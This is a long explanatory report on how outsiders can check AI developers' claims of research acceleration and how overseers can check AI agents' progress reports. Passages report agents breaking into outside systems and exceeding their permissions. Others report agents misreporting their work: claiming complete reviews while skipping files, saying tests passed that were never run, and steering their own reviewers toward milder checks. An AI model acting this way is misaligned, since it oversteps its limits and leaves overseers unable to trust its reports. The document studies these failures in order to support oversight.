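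The scale gives outsiders a more definite measure than "intern", but different people apply it differently. Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings and checked them against its staff's. According to Globaia, Claude gave the same rating as a staff member 59 per cent of the time and came within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task gave the same rating only 35 per cent of the time. One level matters because it separates "collaborates" from "leads". If AI collaborates on about 64 per cent of the work, and another rater would move a tenth of that up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26 to about 32 per cent. The growth since February is much larger than that, so it is probably real if the raters kept applying the scale in the same way.

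The index also can't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time that research took before AI. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would need 74 per cent of the old time, so research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for the 64 per cent on which it collaborates, a project would need 32 + 10 = 42 per cent of the old time, and research would be 2.4 times as fast. In both cases the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

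### Asking developers how much AI helps them

Another way to measure the speed-up is to ask the people who use the tools. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as each person in it.

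METR had reason to be wary of self-reports, because its 2025 trial had found experienced programmers badly misjudging how AI affected their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, since developers who chose for themselves might have used AI mostly on easy tasks and made it look faster than it was. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

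METR paid these developers by the hour, and they had nothing obvious to gain from overstating AI's help, so their error is closer to the planning fallacy than to deceit. Any company's staff survey could contain the same error, even if staff answer honestly, though METR's result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on familiar code.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with better tools. METR (2026) gives these results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

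| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to some readers' treating the 18 per cent as a new finding that AI makes developers faster, because METR had described the data as too compromised for that. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who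 ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time on each task.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves a quarter of the total time. If the developer holds back the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure no saving. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low for this reason. The original trial may have had some of the same bias, since a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks.

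METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. If it gave everyone the same tasks, developers couldn't choose which ones to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. If it assigned each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, developers would have less reason to hold tasks back, but more of those assigned to work without AI might refuse.

Counting output avoids relying on opinions, but it doesn't measure what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive if each line is as good as before, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic conceded that lines of code are a poor measure and that the eightfold figure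 almost certainly overstates the gain.

Tom's Hardware also points to a selection effect in an Anthropic study of research judgment. Models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had picked 129 moments at which the human's choice had room for improvement. A model could do well on those moments and still choose worse than the researchers on typical decisions.

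### Measuring the pace of progress

METR measured progress more directly in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let it examine internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looked at how quickly Anthropic's models improved rather than how busy people or agents were. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index, and METR compared the slope of that index before and after October 2025. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year, so the index has risen roughly twice as fast since then.

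METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main analysis puts Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That lower figure may be nearer the truth if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, because Anthropic's models alone would not show the rivals' earlier progress. It may be too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to do well on these tests. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

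Anthropic's own figures had been lower, and neither amounted to a doubling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who can test only released models will always measure an earlier stage of the work.

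A doubling matters because Anthropic had used that figure as a benchmark. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

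The public sentence may have been true, but it let readers imagine a figure well below two. A threshold encourages such wording because it turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or no. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether the true figure is above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader should ask for the central estimate, the range, and whether the company thinks its estimate might be too high or too low.

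METR had found more basic faults in Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much anyway. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. An outsider without access could have reached the same conclusion from the other evidence, but couldn't have found the miscounted answer.

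### Giving AI agents a real research question

Outsiders can also test a developer's claim about automated research without the developer's records. If AI agents can do research, they should be able to answer a question that researchers are working on now. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and the paper's original authors graded its output. These authors knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer would, and the agent couldn't look up their answer.

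Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and free access to the web. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak experiments and wrote papers about negative results. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach, and each left more than half of its model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one question, failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100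 hours left.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, which may have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They published the reviews, and the logs where they could, so that others can check their work. Before the experiment, they also asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The collaborators gave an agent's paper a median 30 per cent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nearly all the collaborators also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

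These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because OpenAI claims success only on well-defined tasks under human direction, and these agents had an open-ended question and almost no direction. The results are more relevant to the researcher OpenAI has promised for 2028. OpenAI could use the same method to make that date checkable. It could agree now that outside scientists will set, say, 20 unpublished questions in March 2028, and that it will have met the date only if those scientists accept at least 10 of the resulting papers.

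Newer models have since overtaken those in the study. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. That restriction may be a sensible safeguard, but it also stops outsiders from testing those abilities. The paper includes a smaller check that anyone can make, which is to compare a developer's advertising with its system card. OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card.

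### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon test is the best-known outside measure of what AI agents can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

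The method needs tasks that are too hard for the agent, because otherwise its success rate never falls to 50 per cent. By 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

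Globaia estimates that the horizon doubles every 129 days. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 114 hours within a year, or nearly three working weeks. Measuring it will be expensive, because METR would need many new tasks at least that long and skilled people willing to do them. A long horizon also doesn't prove that an agent is ready to work unsupervised, because the agent fails half the tasks of that length, and real work is seldom as well specified as a test.

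### Release dates and a four-year safety goal

Developers usually base their claims that a model is ready for release on their own tests. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. A report like this is easier to believe than an announcement that a model is safe, because a company loses sales by holding a model back. But outsiders don't know how often the model overstepped, or how rarely it would have to overstep to pass. If OpenAI later declares the model ready, they won't be able to tell whether the model improved or the standard was lowered, unless OpenAI publishes the test and the pass mark beforehand.

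Claims to have paused work need the same care. After finding in July that its agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. In August it put tighter restrictions on Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI says this rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that computing power. OpenAI did restrict Astra, but someone who heard only that it had restricted training might have expected a much larger drop in the total.

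OpenAI set its best-known date for a safety result in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it set a goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run many copies of it.

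In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That month, people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received the promised share. The four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people, and that it couldn't assume safety research would keep up.

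OpenAI had called the goal ambitious and hadn't guaranteed success, so missing it wouldn't show that anyone lied. The announcement contained no intermediate milestone for an overseer to check. The promise of computing power was the most concrete part, but only insiders could see whether OpenAI kept it. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing power later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7 per cent of the new total.

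Anthropic has since published such a figure. In one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. Globaia notes that Anthropic counted work as capabilities when it helped safety and capabilities equally, so the figure is low. Repeating the measurement every month would show a trend, which a single week chosen by the company can't.

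### Who can look inside

Many of these claims depend on evidence that only the developer holds. Four groups can see some of it, but none can both see all of it and publish it.

| Who | What they can see | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Internal data, unreleased models and staff, as far as the company agrees | Only what the agreement provides | The company can narrow or redact the work |
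| Auditors | A listed company's accounts, and its safety controls if it agrees | Compulsory for accounts, mostly voluntary for AI safety | No accepted standard for auditing research progress |
| Regulators | Safety documents and incident reports, and in the EU the model itself | Fines | The laws concern risk, not claims of progress |
| Employees | Whatever their jobs show them | Protection against retaliation for certain reports | An overstated claim of progress may not qualify |

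METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access a willing company can give. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic dropped one planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Earlier in the year, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also given METR access to internal models for a joint study of risks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

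Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. Embedded evaluators can watch a claim change from month to month and ask about it before the company makes it public. However, no law obliges Anthropic to keep this promise, and evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to offend it.

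Auditors have stronger powers over a company's finances. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which will require audited accounts and expose it to lawsuits over materially false statements to investors. Financial auditors check revenue, but they don't check whether Claude leads 26 per cent of the research. American law also protects forecasts more than statements of fact. A listed company that attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast is largely safe from private lawsuits over it, but this protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading AI developers had signed an accord with President Trump to police themselves on safety. The accord provides for outside auditors but has no legal force.

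The European Union has the strongest powers to demand information. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those rules apply to models on the European market, so a model used only for the developer's own research may not be covered.

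California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, but doesn't require an outside audit. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Falsely claiming that a model is safe could break such a law, but falsely claiming to have built an AI research intern probably wouldn't.

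Employees often know more than outside inspectors, and some now have legal protection if they speak up. California's frontier AI law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of that law. EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who reports that a company has exaggerated an agent's success rate may not be protected unless the exaggeration also misleads investors or hides a danger.

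Contracts can undercut the legal protections for people who speak out. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A resignation like his shows outsiders that an informed person is worried, but it usually can't include the internal figures they would need to judge whether he is right.

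### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. OpenAI also says it must balance openness against security and protecting proprietary information, but it thinks the law should require companies to publish their progress towards self-improving AI.

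The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods and much weaker for conclusions. A description of the technique that sped up training could help a rival within days, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Anthropic's private estimate of just under two, with the admission that the truth might be higher, revealed no method, yet the public version left it out. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so other experts might have read it differently.

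A developer has a commercial reason to hide its best methods as well as its worst results, so an outsider can't infer bad news from a redaction the way she could from a missing test result. She learns more if someone other than the developer decides what to redact.

California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but requires them to explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The European Commission can read confidential material that it may not publish. A developer could go further and show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator with different prior views, who would publish only whether they agreed with the first. Rivals would learn little, and the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's reading of confidential evidence.

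## Checking the progress reports of AI agents

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind an AI company's claims. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can usually see more, because the software that runs the agent keeps a work record, which lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results. The hospital's manager has no record this complete of her software team's work.

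Few people read the whole record of an agent's actions. In the coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), an agent typically took 59 actions and then wrote a report containing four claims. Developers tend to rely on the report and a few spot checks. In 2026, several research groups compared such reports with the records and found many reports that the records didn't support.

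### Reviews that skipped files

Overclaiming means reporting work, or a degree of completion, that the agent's own records contradict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured it with a test called OverclaimBench. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing program for security faults or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. The agents could read every file, since all the files fitted into the amount of text each model can handle at once. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

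The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. An AI judge then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see what agents missed by not reading them.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
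|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent skipped files and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Agent skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and they make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs. The share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. For an overseer who sees only the reports, it matters more how often a report that admits no gap is wrong. The agent admitted no gap in 988 runs, and 622 of those, or 63 per cent, had one.

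Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed defects even more often, probably in part because many were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot. But because these agents admitted it, their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review.

These rates shouldn't be applied to every task. The researchers used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They chose large, nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to check three short files may well read all three.

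### False reports in everyday work

Real sessions are less controlled than tests, but they show the problems users encounter. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The model found 16,118 such moments, and in 22.58 per cent of them the agent had misreported its own work. Where the conversation showed how a problem ended, whether or not it involved misreporting, the agent had corrected itself unprompted only 3 per cent of the time.

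Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of these problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but they didn't necessarily become more frequent, because the overall rate of problems was falling. For example, if problems fall from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share involving false reports rises from 20 to 25 per cent, false reports fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages. The rise in share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed agents inside code editors and command-line agents separately.

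*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked a random sample of reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, against the records. The sample included reports whether or not the user had objected, so it could capture false reports that a count of complaints would miss because nobody noticed them. Of 435 work reports, 162, or 37.24 per cent, contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

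They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. A claim can belong to more than one group.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent said a search would now show all serious security findings, but the page still asked for only 100 |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
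| Faulty explanation | 12% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence it hadn't traced |
| Evidence from the wrong item or version | 8% | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. Such reports are harder to dismiss than pure invention, because a user who looks for signs of work will find some. A typical user needed three more messages to sort out such a claim, and a tenth of the cases took at least nine.

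Reports also leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 actions and found that reports referred to about one action in eleven. An AI model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of what the agent had done, even when the actions were reduced to six broad types such as reading and writing. Omissions alone are not a fault, since a summary has to leave out most steps. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched its actions. More worryingly, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. An overseer who compares a report with the original plan may therefore be reassured by a match that doesn't reflect the agent's work.

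All three studies draw on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues started their collection of withdrawn claims from Tang and colleagues' list, so the studies don't independently confirm each other. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

### Reports in the middle of a task

An overseer often needs to know how far along an unfinished task is. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents' progress reports on simulated customer-service tasks, such as fixing a slow data connection. They told each agent to end every message with one of four labels to show whether it was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated system and checked its state.

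Four of the eleven models that did the full set of tasks usually left the label out. Most of those that gave it were least accurate in the middle of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90 per cent of the time before they acted and about 88 per cent after they had finished, but only 6 to 12 per cent in between. The newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were right 74 to 100 per cent of the time mid-task but only 48 to 64 per cent after they had finished.

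Most of these errors understated progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed. When the three newest models mislabelled a finished task, they always chose an earlier stage. An overseer who has read about OverclaimBench and adjusts every report downward to correct for optimism would make these reports even less accurate.

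Some of the errors at the end may come from disagreement about what "completed" means. Some tasks were supposed to end with the agent transferring the customer to a person, and an agent might reasonably think the customer's problem wasn't yet solved. Agents also tended to withhold the label until the customer said something that sounded like confirmation. In a second, scripted test, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, although nobody had done any more of the task. The agents may have been reporting that their own part was over. An overseer should therefore define "completed" by the state of the work, as the hospital's manager did with "ready", and not by whether the agent has anything left to do.

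Such labels matter when software uses them to decide when an agent should stop. In one run, the agent declared itself done when the connection had reached only 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200, and the software ended the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't rely on the agent's label alone when it can check the state of the task directly. They also found that accurate labels and good work don't always go together. For example, GPT-5.5 mislabelled its progress both times it reported during one task but still completed it properly.

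### Forecasts of success and time

A readiness date requires a forecast, and there is much less evidence about how well agents forecast their own work. Wang and colleagues review a few related experiments. In one, researchers compared agents' estimates of their progress on phone and computer tasks with the judgments of human annotators. In another, agents reported their progress as a percentage, but there was often no true percentage to compare it with. Those agents also did worse when they had to give a percentage as they worked. In a third, agents that judged their own progress in a loop accepted a lack of progress as improvement.

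An agent's plan is also a forecast, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do or how long the work will take. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents never carried out about 28 per cent of the steps they had announced. The research agent that planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five was an extreme case. Abandoning a plan needn't be a mistake, and developers were no more likely to rewrite the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan.

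An overseer can test an AI agent's forecasts much faster than a human team's, because she can give it many tasks in a week. Suppose she asks for a probability of success before each of 50 tasks, the agent says 80 per cent every time, and 30 succeed. If 80 per cent were right, only about one in a thousand sets of 50 tasks would have 30 or fewer successes. She should treat the agent's next "80 per cent" on similar work as roughly 60. This record becomes much less useful when the developer replaces the model, since the new one may be better at the work, worse at forecasting, or both.

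An agent's estimate of "two days" could refer to its own running time or to a person's effort, so the overseer should ask which it means and note the actual running time beside each estimate.

### Why agents misreport

Many researchers suspect that training leads agents to overstate their progress. Developers train agents partly on scores from graders, often other AI models, which may see little beyond the agent's final report. Suppose an honest report of partial work scores 0.4, while a false claim to have finished scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if not. The false claim scores higher on average if the grader catches it less than 60 per cent of the time.

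Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could lead to overclaiming. False claims may have earned high scores, as in this example. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it reported, so its training never distinguished finishing a task from saying it had finished. They tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". That diagnosis rests mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult tasks.

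An agent may also lose track of what it has done. On a long task, the record can grow longer than the model can handle at once, so the software has to shorten or drop the earlier parts. Redwood Research reports that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room. But lost context can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues traced only 4 per cent of all the problems they found to it, and every model had room to spare for OverclaimBench's files. Asking an agent directly whether it has completed all its instructions takes almost no effort, and when Redwood Research did so, the agent typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so the information was still available to it.

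The third possible cause is delegation. Many agents can assign parts of a task to other copies, called subagents, and then report on the whole. The main agent may know about that work only from what the subagents reported, much as the Secretary of Defense knew about the A-12 only through several layers of the Navy. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. The models more often touched every file when they used subagents. But when reviews still had gaps, the Claude models' reports were misleading more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models' reports were nearly always misleading either way.

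The same problem affects agents that review other agents. Redwood Research found that an agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a milder review. The overseer should write those instructions herself, say what kind of cheating to look for, and tell the reviewer not to trust the first agent's summary.

None of these studies shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. The same false report could come from an agent that had learned to impress graders, one that had lost track of its work, or one that had believed a subagent. Tang and colleagues' method couldn't identify a cause for nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that nobody has to judge intent. Redwood Research says it would call a person who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but it suspects the behavior comes from habits picked up in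 training, not a deliberate plan. An overseer can reject a false report without knowing why the agent wrote it. The reason matters more when she decides how far to trust the record, since a confused agent has no reason to tamper with it.

### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly reported success even though most of its evidence was sound. A user wanted the agent to update a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes waiting for a project's owners to accept it. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy, so the pull request hadn't changed.

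The first step in checking an agent's progress report is to split it into claims that could be true or false separately. "Done" covers at least four claims: the agent merged the changes, the tests passed, the agent uploaded the result, and the pull request now contains the work. Claims that something didn't happen need checking too. If an agent says it left the settings alone, the record should contain no action that changed them.

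Next, the overseer looks for the action behind each claim. Sometimes there isn't one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. About a third of the claims in the reports they studied described outcomes, such as a fixed bug. For an outcome, the overseer needs to find both the action meant to produce it and the action that verified it.

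The third step is the one that exposes most overstatements. The overseer asks whether the evidence concerns the same object, covers the whole scope and comes from the right version. Yang and colleagues' cases include failures of each kind:

- An agent edited a list on a settings page and reported the change as if it had made it to a different part of the program, so its evidence was about the wrong object.
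- An agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real service, in 19 thousandths of a second, and said the plug-in should start normally. The real one froze, because the test had covered too little.
- An agent reported that a new release was running well, but the successful health check belonged to the previous version.

For the pull request, the results look like this.

| Claim | What the record contains | Does the evidence cover the claim? |
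|---|---|---|
| The agent merged the changes | A merged version of the files | Yes |
| The tests passed | 225 passing tests | Yes, for the parts they test |
| The agent uploaded the result | A successful upload to the main copy | Yes, but the user needed it in the other copy |
| The pull request contains the work | Nothing | No |

Finally, the overseer repeats whatever checks she can. Here she would open the pull request and check that its latest version has the same identifier as the one the agent tested. If it does, she can have the tests run again outside the agent's control. The actual user noticed that the pull request page still showed the old conflicts between files.

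The overseer should choose at least one of those tests herself. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of agent runs and found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. Agents often checked their work against criteria they had made up, and missed real errors.

Overseers don't have time to check every sentence of a progress report. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, release or build on, and checking these routinely rather than only when something looks wrong. Overseers can choose when to check as they would for a human team.

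An overseer who checks only what the report claims will miss whatever it omits, so it helps to search the record of the agent's actions for dangerous ones as well. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 0.3 per cent of actions matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one such action for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read them all.

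### Letting another model do the checking

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to automate most of this. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report, compare them with the earlier record, and flag those that are false or unsupported, along with the evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked.

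| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The overall score counts both missed claims and false alarms, and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. The percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, of which FaithDetector missed about 60 and the simple request about 195. So careful instructions removed about two-thirds of the misses without a better model.

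The accuracy of an alarm also depends on how common false claims are. About one claim in five was unfaithful here. If agents improved until only one in twenty was, and the tool's error rates stayed the same, only about 67 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Whether some alarms count as correct also depends on how strict the overseer wants to be. FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing a package had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. The human checkers accepted the claim, since a successful installation normally creates that file.

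Other AI checkers have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model decide whether the recorded actions supported each of 99 claims, and then judged the same claims by hand. The model accepted 67 per cent of them, and the human judge accepted 36 per cent. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts after that. An overseer who wants to rely on an automatic checker can test it the same way, by judging 50 or 100 claims herself before she looks at its answers.

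### Training agents to report honestly

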